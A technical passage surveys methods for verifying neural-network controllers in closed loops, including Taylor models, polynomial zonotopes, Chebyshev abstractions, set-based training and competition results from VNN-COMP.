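Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino applied Taylor models to differential equations in the 1990s. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, give the arithmetic that a verifier needs. To add two Taylor models, it adds the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, drops the terms r above a chosen degree, and collects everything else in the new remainder:

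I_f · B(p_g) + B(p_f) · I_g + I_f · I_g + B(r),

where B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p. For example, squaring x ± 0.1 for x between −1 and 1 gives x² ± 0.21 if the program keeps terms up to degree 2. If it keeps only linear terms, the x² moves into the remainder and the link to x is gone.

In a closed loop, the variables of the polynomial are the coordinates of the starting state x₀. After any number of rounds, the current state is still a polynomial in x₀ plus a remainder. An engineer can substitute a specific starting state to get a small box that contains the state reached from it after that many rounds.

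A polynomial zonotope extends the zonotope by letting symbols multiply one another. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate it with the set

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁,

where every symbol lies between −1 and 1. The α symbols may appear in several generators, alone or in products, and these shared appearances carry the curved links. Each β belongs to a single generator, and the β generators together form an ordinary zonotope that collects approximation errors. The whole set can bend, so it need not be convex.

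The two representations differ mainly in how they store those errors. A Taylor model keeps them in a box, which loses precision through wrapping under linear maps, while a polynomial zonotope keeps them in its zonotope part, which linear maps transform exactly.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) counts polynomial zonotopes as enclosures of the range only, because their symbols are not the coordinates of the starting state. Kochdumper and colleagues emphasise that the state and the action share the same α symbols. This sharing is enough for the action to cancel against the state, but it does not by itself show which starting states lead to trouble.

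### What the polynomials cost

The obvious drawback is the number of terms. A polynomial of degree up to 4 has 210 terms in six variables, 1,820 in twelve and 10,626 in twenty. The verifier stores one polynomial for every coordinate of the state and, inside the network, one for every neuron. Disturbances increase the number of terms further if each round introduces new variables.

Composition also raises the degree. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each activation by a quadratic function. A set with h α-generators then needs h more for the squares and h(h − 1)/2 for the mixed products, so six generators become 27 after one layer and 405 after two. Merging terms with the same exponents reduces the 405 to 209, but a third layer can still produce about 3,000. Taylor models avoid this growth by cutting off every polynomial at a fixed degree. Polynomial zonotopes use order reduction, which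 moves small terms into the error part and loses their dependencies. Kochdumper and colleagues sometimes avoid the growth by using linear approximations in the deeper layers. In their open-loop tests on the aircraft networks, they used quadratic approximations in only the first two of six hidden layers.

A zonotope's range can be computed exactly, but a polynomial zonotope's range has to be approximated. The verifier needs a range for every neuron before it can approximate the activation, and finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is a hard optimisation problem. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore bound each term separately. A term with only even exponents lies between 0 and its coefficient, and any other term lies between plus and minus its coefficient. For α + α², this gives −1 to 2, while the true range is −0.25 to 2. The rule ignores that both terms contain the same α, so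 computing the bounds reintroduces dependency loss.

### One control period

POLAR starts each control period with a Taylor model of the state, written in the coordinates of x₀. It applies the weights and biases of the network's first layer directly to the polynomials. It then bounds each neuron's input range and chooses a polynomial that approximates the activation over that range, with an interval for the approximation error. It substitutes the neuron's input into this polynomial, cuts off the high-degree terms and adds the error to the remainder. It repeats these steps for each layer, and the last layer gives the action as a polynomial in x₀.

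The plant analysis then starts from the state and the action together, treating the held action as an extra, constant coordinate. The program divides the control period into short time steps. In each step, it builds a polynomial in x₀ and time by repeatedly substituting a trial solution into the differential equation and integrating. It then looks for a remainder interval that the same operation maps into itself, which proves that the polynomial plus this interval contains every true solution. Setting time to the end of the period gives the state for the next period. Because the state and the action are polynomials in the same variables, passing them from the controller to the plant does not require discarding the dependence of the action on the state.

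Smooth activations such as tanh have a Taylor expansion, but a ReLU has none at its kink. Huang and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials there, which are weighted averages of the function's values at evenly spaced points. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function, such as a ReLU, never falls below the function. For a ReLU, the gap is largest at zero, where the ReLU itself is zero, so the polynomial's value there is exactly the maximum error.

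A more accurate polynomial approximation can give a larger enclosure. Huang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of a sigmoid with errors of at most 0.00019 and 0.00024. When the input is a Taylor model with a remainder of ±0.1, the more accurate cubic produces a remainder of about 0.047, compared with 0.025 for the other, because its larger cubic coefficient magnifies the uncertainty already in the input. POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation for each neuron and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after substitution.

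### When the remainder takes over

In the running example, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial gives

ReLU(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125 ± 0.125.

The other neuron has the same formula with −0.5x. The squared terms cancel in the difference, and the next state is 0.5x ± 0.125, which lies in [−0.625, 0.625]. A linear zonotope gave a bound of 0.75. Even a degree 8 polynomial lowers the bound only to about 0.57.

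In the second round, the state's remainder of ±0.125 is an interval with no symbol attached. The network carries it into the action, so the plant adds the two intervals without cancelling anything. The polynomial part still halves each round, but the remainder soon grows by a factor of nearly 1.9 each round, more than a plain box would.

| Half-width after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 10 rounds |
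|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor model, interval remainder | 0.625 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 57.1 |
| Taylor model, shrink-wrapped each round | 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.0091 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.00098 |

Shrink wrapping repairs this by absorbing the remainder into the polynomial. After the first round, the program replaces 0.5x₀ ± 0.125 with 0.625x₀, which covers the same interval. The error is now expressed in terms of x₀, so the next action can cancel part of it. But the polynomial no longer follows individual runs. The run from x₀ = 1 is at 0.5, while the enlarged polynomial puts it at 0.625. In several dimensions, the method also fails when the polynomial has almost flattened the set, as does the parallelepiped method for differential equations.

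Preconditioning keeps the remainder but changes the coordinates in which it accumulates. The program writes the state as an outer map applied to an inner Taylor model. It can choose an outer map whose axes turn with the motion, as Lohner's rectangles do, so that boxing the errors in those coordinates adds less area. Ivanov's group built both preconditioning and shrink wrapping into Verisig 2.0, a verifier for sigmoid and tanh controllers. Huang and colleagues argue that composing Taylor models layer by layer loses too much precision even with both techniques.

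Their own remedy, symbolic remainders, works inside the network. The program stores each remainder as a box and a matrix. It multiplies the matrices of successive layers and computes an interval only when it needs one, which avoids re-boxing the linear part at every layer. The bookkeeping takes time quadratic in the number of layers. On a quadrotor with 12 states, with polynomials of degree 3 and an initial set of radius 0.1, symbolic remainders reduced the remainder of one coordinate after 50 control steps from 0.0018 to 0.00022. They also reduced the running time from 352 to 287 seconds, because smaller sets save work in later steps.

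Polynomial zonotopes need less of this machinery because they keep their errors as generators. In the rotating version of the running example, a polynomial zonotope that uses quadratic approximations and keeps all its generators has a half-width of 0.017 after ten rounds, compared with 0.15 for a linear zonotope. The true loop is linear and the squares cancel, so the gain comes only from a closer fit at the kinks.

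### Six ways to join the network to the plant

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, turned the network into a differential equation. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, the function g(t) = σ(tx) therefore starts at 0.5 when t = 0, follows

g′ = x g (1 − g),

and reaches σ(x) at t = 1. Verisig runs one such equation per neuron for one unit of artificial time, then switches to the next layer. The network becomes a hybrid system, meaning one that alternates between continuous motion and sudden switches. Ivanov and colleagues joined it to the plant and gave the whole to Flow*, an existing program that encloses solutions with Taylor models.

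One of their tests was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to reverse first to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They tried to prove that a controller with 32 hidden neurons would always reach the top with a score of at least 90. They divided the starting positions into 13 pieces because the controller behaves very differently from one end of the range to the other. They proved the claim for twelve pieces in a total of three hours. The proof failed for the thirteenth, and a simulation from its far end scored 88, so the controller does violate the claim there.

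*ReachNN* (2019) instead fits a single Bernstein polynomial to the whole network over the current set, bounds the error and passes the result to Flow*. This works for any continuous activation, but the fit needs samples that cover the input space, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of boxes does in splitting. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR avoid this by approximating each neuron's activation function, which has only one input.

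JuliaReach, a toolbox for reachability analysis, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant because each is the best available tool for its half of the loop. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* explains that naive conversion between the two loses dependencies in every control period, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. The paper's algorithm is designed to limit that loss.

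CORA, a toolbox from Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the controller and the plant. Kochdumper and colleagues combine the sets of states and actions by matching generators that share a symbol, which preserves the dependencies between states and actions without converting to another set representation. Trapiello and colleagues similarly extend their labelled zonotopes to symbolic polynotopes, whose labelled terms may be products of symbols.

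| Tool | How it encloses the network | What the plant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | As differential equations, run in Flow* | Taylor model |
| ReachNN | One Bernstein polynomial for the whole network | Taylor model |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor expansion of each neuron | Taylor model |
| POLAR | Taylor or Bernstein polynomial for each neuron | Taylor model |
| JuliaReach | Zonotope | Taylor model, converted from the zonotope |
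| CORA | Quadratic or linear function for each neuron | Polynomial zonotope with the state's symbols |

Wang and colleagues tested how much these links matter. They compared POLAR-Express, a faster version of POLAR, with six alternatives, including a deliberately simple combination in which α,β-CROWN computed the range of the actions and Flow* computed the plant's motion. Their main table has 29 cases with two to twelve network inputs. POLAR-Express settled all 29. The combination settled two and returned "unknown" on the other 27, although α,β-CROWN is among the best tools for bounding a network in isolation. The combination was also slow, because large enclosures make the plant analysis harder in every later round. This is good evidence that a precise range for the action cannot replace its link to the state, but it does not show that the link has to be curved, since the combination discarded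 the linear part as well.

The ranking among the polynomial tools is less certain. Kochdumper and colleagues reported that CORA was much faster than its rivals, taking 2 seconds on a cruise-control problem against POLAR's 312, but they took the rival times from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express and chose the settings for its competitors, ran all the tools on one machine. On their version of the cruise-control problem, CORA took 3.7 seconds and POLAR-Express 2.8. On the attitude control of a rigid body, CORA took 1.9 seconds and POLAR-Express 8.6. On the quadrotor, however, simulated runs left the sets that CORA had computed, so those sets were not enclosures. All these tools have changed since, and the 2026 competition is a better guide to their current speed.

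Large initial sets remain difficult for Taylor models. On POLAR's quadrotor, degree-4 polynomials took 270 seconds for an initial radius of 0.05 and 396 seconds for 0.2, but 1,271 seconds for 0.4. At 0.4, every lower degree failed, and degree 4 succeeded only with both symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials.

### Changing only the polynomial

Wide sets are difficult partly because a Taylor expansion matches a function and its derivatives at only one point, the centre of the set. The series for 1/(1 + x²) around zero converges only for |x| < 1, although the function is smooth on the whole real line. This is because the denominator vanishes at the imaginary numbers ±i, and a Taylor series cannot converge farther from its centre than the nearest such point. For the sigmoid around zero, this distance is π. A controller might use a sharper sigmoid, σ(x/τ) with τ < 1, to switch quickly between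 two modes. The distance is then smallest when the set is centred on the switch, where it is πτ.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant. The interpolant matches the function at points across the whole range, more densely towards the ends, and so controls the worst error across the set. These are the largest errors for a sigmoid between −4 and 4, a range that extends slightly past π on either side of zero.

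| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

They prove that the table reflects a general rule. Let d be the distance to the nearest singularity, and assume that this singularity is one of a pair of simple poles off the real axis, as it is for the sigmoid. To keep the error below a tolerance ε with degree N, a Taylor polynomial can cover a half-width of at most about d · ε^(1/N), which is less than d at every degree. A Chebyshev polynomial can cover any width, but the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width. For a sigmoid and a tolerance of one millionth, a polynomial of degree 32 covers a half-width of about 2.1 with Taylor and 5.1 with Chebyshev.

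In the closed-loop experiment, the Chebyshev and Taylor versions differ only in their polynomial approximation. Both use the same polynomial zonotopes, order reduction, time steps and tolerance, and computing the coefficients takes the same order of time. Xie and Alanwar searched for the largest initial set that each version could propagate to the time horizon. The table gives the Chebyshev width divided by the Taylor width, at degree 4.

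| System | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators (polynomial) | exactly 1 |
| Planar orbit under gravity | 1.02 |
| Cruise control, tanh network | 1.05 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Oscillator with sigmoid-switched damping | 1.09–1.16 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1.11–1.22 |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |

The two programs give identical results on polynomial systems because polynomial zonotopes handle sums and products without approximating any function, so both programs carry out the same operations. Their results matched in every digit across 280 paired runs. The change also brought no benefit on ReLU networks, which, like polynomials, have no complex singularities to avoid.

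Small differences in width can decide a verdict. For each of the two damped oscillators, the claim was that both coordinates stay within 3.2 for 100 steps and end within 0.5. At an initial size between the two limits, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 on one system and step 21 on the other, so the verdict was "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the claim for both. On the cart with the sigmoid network, raising the Taylor degree from 4 to 8 did not help, and the proof failed at the same initial size.

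But these initial sets are large. At the sizes specified in the competition problems, both versions proved every claim Xie and Alanwar tried, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. With the sigmoid network on the cart, Taylor failed only when the initial box was about 76 times wider than specified, and Chebyshev only at about 102 times. An engineer with a narrow initial set would gain nothing by switching to Chebyshev. Xie and Alanwar also report that their first runs gave ratios of 1.33 to 1.38 on loops where the ratios are now 1.09 to 1.22. The earlier Taylor version's error bounds were 9 to 30 times too loose on the sigmoids, and tightening them removed much of Chebyshev's apparent advantage.

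The certificates cover a discrete-time map that advances the plant by one step using fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a standard numerical formula. A claim about the continuous motion would also need bounds on the formula's error and on the states between steps. Both versions omit these bounds, so the comparison between the two versions is fair, but a direct comparison with Flow* or JuliaReach is not.

Users who prefer simple sets can split the initial set instead. Xie and Alanwar tried this on the oscillator with rational damping, halving the set along its widest direction whenever a run failed. Just below the largest set that Chebyshev could handle in one piece, Taylor needed three runs and Chebyshev one. For two larger sets, Taylor needed five and seven runs, while Chebyshev needed three and five. Matching Chebyshev therefore took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs, on a single system with two state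 variables. Splitting did better in an open-loop test on a tanh classifier with two inputs. At one perturbation size, Taylor failed to certify 24.7 per cent of the input plane and Chebyshev 23.6 per cent. Cutting each Taylor box in two reduced its share to 22.1 per cent, for twice the computation.

Chebyshev polynomials improve the closed-loop results far less than their approximation errors would suggest. At degree 4, their standard derivative-based error bound is 16 times smaller than that of Taylor polynomials, yet switching to them enlarged no initial set by more than 67 per cent. Xie and Alanwar traced the gap to the remainder. Their program stores each step's approximation errors in an axis-aligned box and boxes them again at the next step, which brings back the wrapping effect of the rotating square. On the oscillator with sigmoid-switched damping, both versions failed at nearly the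 same initial size at degree 8 and above. Simulations showed that the true sets there stayed less than 1 wide and eventually shrank to a point, while the box kept growing. This wrapping already limits the results at degree 4. Better polynomials can't remove it, so Xie and Alanwar propose carrying the errors in Lohner's turning frames, but they have not built this yet.

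## Train the controller so that a coarse set is enough

The methods described so far take the network as given and look for sets that enclose its outputs tightly. But many networks could control the same plant about equally well, and some are far easier to enclose. Researchers who work on training therefore want to spend the computing time on training such a network before the proof begins. An engineer trains the controller once, and every later proof then starts from a network whose sets stay small.

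### Two networks for one control law

The controller in the running example has an equivalent that is easier to verify:

u = −0.25 (ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x)).

For every x between −1 and 1 this equals −0.5x, as before. But both neurons are now active throughout that range, so the zonotope transformer is exact. It bounds the next state by [−0.5, 0.5], compared with [−0.75, 0.75] for the original network. The analysis of the rotating version with two coordinates also becomes exact. The two networks differ only outside [−1, 1], which no run reaches.

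Training can find such networks if its objective penalizes the size of the output set. Consider a neuron ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the task requires it to pass on x with slope s. The zonotope transformer gives the neuron a slope of (1 + b)/2 and an error of (1 − b²)/4. The next layer must scale the slope to s, which scales the error to s(1 − b)/2. Raising b therefore shrinks the output set until, at b = 1, the neuron is always on and the error is zero. If the task does not require the neuron, the penalty drives its slope to zero instead.

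The same penalty reduces dependency loss inside the network. Suppose a network computes x as 3x − 2x, along two separate paths. A box verifier adds the magnitudes of the coefficients and gets a range five times as wide as the true one. It would get the exact range if the network passed x along a single path, so penalising the width of the box favours the single path.

Training cannot remove the cancellation between controller and plant, because feedback works through that cancellation. The box verifier still returns [−1.5, 1.5] after one round for the easier network. Interval-certified networks can approximate any continuous function, but that result applies only to the network without the plant.

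### Sets in the training loop

Ordinary training passes single inputs through the network, computes a loss, and then computes how that loss changes with each weight. Training on sets does the same with an enclosure. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the program puts a box around each training input, passes the box through the network and computes the loss for the worst output in the resulting box. Box transformers consist of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so standard software can compute their gradients. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds interval bounds to the training objective as penalty terms, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in every later layer.

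Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, propagate zonotopes and penalise their size directly. Their loss for one training input is

(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) · (size of the output zonotope),

where ε is the radius of the input set and τ sets the balance. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. Its gradient with respect to each generator is a positive multiple of that generator, so a training step shortens them all and pulls every point of the set towards the centre. The gradient also has to pass through the transformer. The slope and error of each neuron's strip depend on its input range, from l to u, and this range depends on the weights and biases of earlier layers. This is how a penalty on the output can move a neuron's range away from zero.

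Koller and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. They counted the test images for which a single zonotope pass proves the network robust, meaning that no small change to the image alters its classification. On handwritten digits, they compared the method with adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to cause errors. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 98.4 per cent of the images, but the zonotope pass could not prove it robust on any of them. The set-trained network withstood attacks on 97.5 per cent and was proved robust on 95.9 per cent. The output sets had an average size of 276 for the adversarially trained network and 1.85 for the set-trained one.

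### Set-based reinforcement learning

Controllers often learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to this setting. It builds on a standard algorithm with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Ordinary training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

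In the set-based version, every measured coordinate may be wrong by up to ε. At each step the program puts a box of radius ε around the measured state and passes it through the actor as a zonotope. The plant receives the action at the centre of the result. When the program updates the actor, it moves the centre towards a higher estimated reward and shrinks the generators, using a penalty on the logarithm of the set's width. One variant propagates sets through the actor only. A second also propagates them through the critic to penalise the spread in estimated reward.

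Wendl and colleagues trained controllers for four tasks: a quadrotor that moves only vertically, a quadrotor in a vertical plane, an inverted pendulum, and a robot that must drive around an obstacle. The actors had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU neurons. For each task, they trained with five random seeds at ε = 0.1. They then used CORA, the toolbox based on polynomial zonotopes, to enclose all runs under measurement errors of various sizes. They calculated the controller's guaranteed minimum reward from the worst state in each enclosure.

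The set-trained controllers remained verifiable for measurement errors up to 9 times larger than the other controllers could tolerate, though the factor varied between tasks. On the vertical quadrotor, the proof of stability held even at an error of 0.15, larger than any error in training. Adversarially trained controllers did better under the attack they were trained against, but their guaranteed reward was no higher than that of ordinary controllers.

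On the three tasks with reported times, training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long with sets propagated through the actor alone, and 4 to 5 times as long with sets propagated through both networks. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, propagating sets through the actor alone made training take nearly eight times as long. No verifier can yet enclose that robot's motion, so Wendl and colleagues could test its controller only with random noise and attacks.

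The controllers also lost some reward. With little or no measurement error, the actor-only variant could do worse than ordinary training, and its vertical quadrotor climbed more slowly and reached the goal later. The reason can be seen in the running example, where a controller with gain k turns a measurement error of ε into an action error of kε. A penalty on the set of actions therefore lowers the gain, which also makes the controller correct more slowly.

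A penalty on the next state would reverse this incentive if the domain tracks how the action depends on the state. The true half-width of the next state, 1 − k, falls as the gain k rises towards 1, but a plain box gives 1 + k. Training on the box's bound would therefore push the gain towards zero and produce a controller that does nothing. Immrax can avoid this because it bounds the action on each face of the box separately. According to Sasaki and colleagues, engineers can compute gradients through the whole tool and use them to train controllers with closed-loop guarantees.

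Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, start from a planned path and work backwards from the goal, computing zonotopes of plant states from which some permitted action leads safely into the next zonotope. They then train the network to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope. These sets prove that a safe action exists but not that the network chooses it, and the final guarantee on the network is only statistical. The paper describes the use of reachability in training controllers as still relatively underexplored.

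### One robot, two controllers

The 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers includes a direct test of whether set-based training makes proofs easier. A robot starts in a square 0.2 wide and must reach a goal region after six seconds without touching an obstacle. Its controller acts every 0.2 seconds, for thirty rounds. The organisers supply two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training. The table shows what each tool needed to prove that the robot meets these requirements.

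| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. Immrax again modeled the controller as acting continuously, so its proof covers a slightly different control loop.

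Changing the network made CORA about 180 times faster and let JuliaReach, which had failed before, complete a proof in under eight seconds. Wendl and colleagues also ran NNV, which uses star sets, in their own tests on a similar task. It failed to verify the standard controller and took 32 minutes to verify the set-trained one.

This is strong evidence that training can matter as much as the choice of tool, but it comes from one task and one pair of networks. The times also do not show why the proof became easier. The set-trained controller may produce smaller enclosures, or it may steer farther from the obstacle, which leaves more room for enclosures of the same size. Either would be useful in practice, but only smaller enclosures would support the argument about abstract domains.

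### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

For years, training on looser enclosures worked better in experiments than training on tighter ones, contrary to what one would expect. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit classifier with each of five kinds of enclosure, then certified each resulting network with the kind used to train it. They measured the tightness of each kind separately, by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network.

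| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Images certified | Bounds jump as weights change | Highly sensitive to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| Boxes at unstable neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| CROWN, with box ranges for hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

With a perfect optimiser, this could not happen to a bound that is always at least as tight as boxes, such as the one in the second row. The tighter bound can certify any network that boxes can, so the best network under that bound is at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the optimisation and proposed the two properties in the last columns.

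The jumps in CROWN's bounds come from its rule for the lower line of a ReLU. Take ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight that training can change. If w is slightly below zero, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If w is slightly above zero, the rule sets the slope to 1, and the bound drops to w − 1, or nearly −1. Suppose w is 0.01 and the training objective is to raise this bound. A gradient step increases w, which improves the bound gradually, but lowering w to just below zero would raise the bound by almost 1. A large network has such a jump wherever an unstable neuron's range is symmetric about zero.

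Zonotope bounds have no jumps, but they are complicated functions of the weights. Each strip's slope is u/(u − l), so every layer divides by quantities that depend on earlier weights. Jovanović and colleagues express the bounds as ratios of polynomials in the size of a change to the first layer's weights. The degree stays at 1 for boxes, but for zonotopes and CROWN it can reach 6M² in a network with two hidden layers of M neurons, which is 24,576 for the robot's controller. This is a worst case, but a function of high degree can have many poor local optima where gradient steps get stuck.

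They then tried to fix the tighter bounds. Removing the jumps often made a bound looser or more sensitive, and none of the modified versions outperformed boxes. Jumps and sensitivity both fit the results well, but the experiments could not measure how much each contributes.

### What has changed since

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the optimiser and keeping the bounds. They add small random changes to the weights and average the loss over them, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes and flattens small local optima. On digits with small perturbations, ordinary training certified 91.2 per cent of images with boxes and 90.0 per cent with DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.5 per cent and boxes fell to 87.0. The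 tighter bounds now did better, which is good evidence that the difficulty lay in the optimisation.

For large perturbations, ordinary training with boxes still certified more than smoothed DeepPoly, at 77.2 per cent against 74.3 per cent. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations require the stronger restriction that boxes place on the network. The best image classifiers are also too large to train with DeepPoly. Size matters less for controllers, since the robot's network has fewer than 5,000 weights, while the smallest network in Balauca and colleagues' main comparison with leading methods has 166,000.

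Koller and colleagues also got better results with zonotopes than with boxes when they kept their size penalty and changed only the domain. On images of digits, training with zonotopes gave proofs for 96.1 per cent of images, and training with boxes for 95.4 per cent. But on harder images, their set-trained networks often did worse than networks trained with established interval methods. On photographs of house numbers, interval training gave proofs for 46.9 per cent and zonotope training for 39.6 per cent.

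Boxes remain the usual choice for training classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval bounds at the core of all recent leading methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes their popularity to how well they optimise, but notes that tighter bounds are preferred in verifiers that split cases. Training needs only a useful gradient, not the sound bounds a proof requires, because a verifier checks the finished network. Several leading methods therefore propagate a box smaller than the real input region. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists these smaller boxes and adversarial terms as remedies for the excessive restriction imposed by full-sized boxes.

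There is much less evidence for controllers, but it suggests the opposite. Wendl and colleagues successfully trained small network controllers with zonotopes, but they did not train the same controllers with boxes, so their study does not show how much the tighter domain contributed.

### Objections to changing the network

Set-based training can reduce performance substantially. On small colour photographs, Koller and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network classified 83.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent for their set-trained network and 46.5 per cent for one trained with boxes. Defenders reply that a single zonotope pass produced no proofs for the adversarially trained network, so the comparison is between a measured average and a guarantee. The engineer can also adjust the balance between accuracy and proofs by changing τ. On digits,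 raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of images with proofs from 89.4 to 94.0 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it to 0.3 reduced both. The loss may be acceptable for a quadrotor that arrives a little late, but not for a collision-avoidance system that turns late.

The navigation results largely answer the concern that training tunes the network to one verifier. The Munich group that developed set-based training also develops CORA, and a network trained to keep zonotopes small might be no easier for other tools to verify, but tools from four other groups also verified the set-trained controller. All of these tools keep linear dependencies in some form, whether as zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds or polytopes. None of them carried plain boxes through both network and plant, and the running example suggests that plain boxes would still fail. So training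 has been shown to make a moderately coarse domain sufficient, but not the coarsest one.

Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that training alone guarantees nothing and that someone still has to verify the trained controller. If the proof fails, the engineer can retrain with a stronger penalty, an option that no choice of domain provides. However, very large penalties slowed their training or kept it from converging to a good controller.

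None of this helps if the engineer cannot change the controller. The network may come from a supplier, or a regulator may have approved those exact weights after long testing. The engineer could train a second network to imitate it under a size penalty, but the proof would cover only the imitation, and the testing would have to start again. With a fixed network, the engineer can choose only the domain and what to do when the first attempt returns "unknown".

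## When a proof fails: which refinement buys most

An answer of "unknown" may mean that the claim is false, in which case no refinement will prove it. If the claim is true, the verifier has to become more precise. Supporters of simple sets would split the failed set into pieces and run the same fast analysis on each, while supporters of richer shapes would keep the set whole and describe it in more detail. Both usually search for a counterexample first, because the search is quick and a single counterexample disproves the claim.

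### False alarm or fault

Simulating random starting states finds the easy faults, and a gradient attack finds more. The attack uses a margin that is positive while the claim holds and negative once it fails. It simulates one run, computes how the margin changes with the starting state, and moves the starting state to lower the margin. If the new state is outside the initial set, the attack moves it back inside.

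Results from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) show how well such attacks work. The competition gives each tool a network, an input region, a claim and a time limit. One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole input region without splitting it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 claims, compared with the winner's 1,982. On these problems, a simple attack thus finds most of the counterexamples that the winner finds, but most of the proofs need refinement.

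A failed attack does not prove that a property holds. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025, contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. SobolBox, a tool entered in the competition, declares a claim proved if the outputs it has sampled and optimised stay clear of a violation. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox under their strict rule for counterexamples, and 437 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed the violation by up to one millionth.

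Rounding can change the result in such borderline cases. The organisers of the 2025 competition found inputs that violated a claim on one machine and satisfied it on another. Adding a tolerance is a poor remedy because it changes the problem, so one tool can prove the original claim while another correctly refutes the loosened one. Since 2026, the organisers have replayed every counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses the violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the claim.

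The failed proof can also suggest where to look. Suppose the claim in the running example is that |x| is at most 0.7 after one round. The zonotope for the next state,

0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃,

reaches 0.75, so the proof fails. That value requires ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −1 and ε₃ = 1. The first symbol stands for the starting state, so the suspect run starts at x = 1. Simulating it gives 0.5, and the counterexample is spurious. The other two symbols locate the error. With ε₂ = −1, the first neuron outputs 0.5 at x = 1, where a real ReLU outputs 1. With ε₃ = 1, the second neuron outputs 0, which is correct. The first neuron is therefore the one to refine. Refuting this one point does not clear the rest of the overlap, though, so the verifier still has to find a proof.

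### Cutting the input or fixing a neuron's sign

Most refinement uses branch and bound. The program keeps a list of unresolved pieces of the problem, takes one, and computes its bounds. If the bounds prove the claim for that piece, the program discards it. Otherwise it splits the piece in two and returns both halves to the list. The claim is proved once the list is empty.

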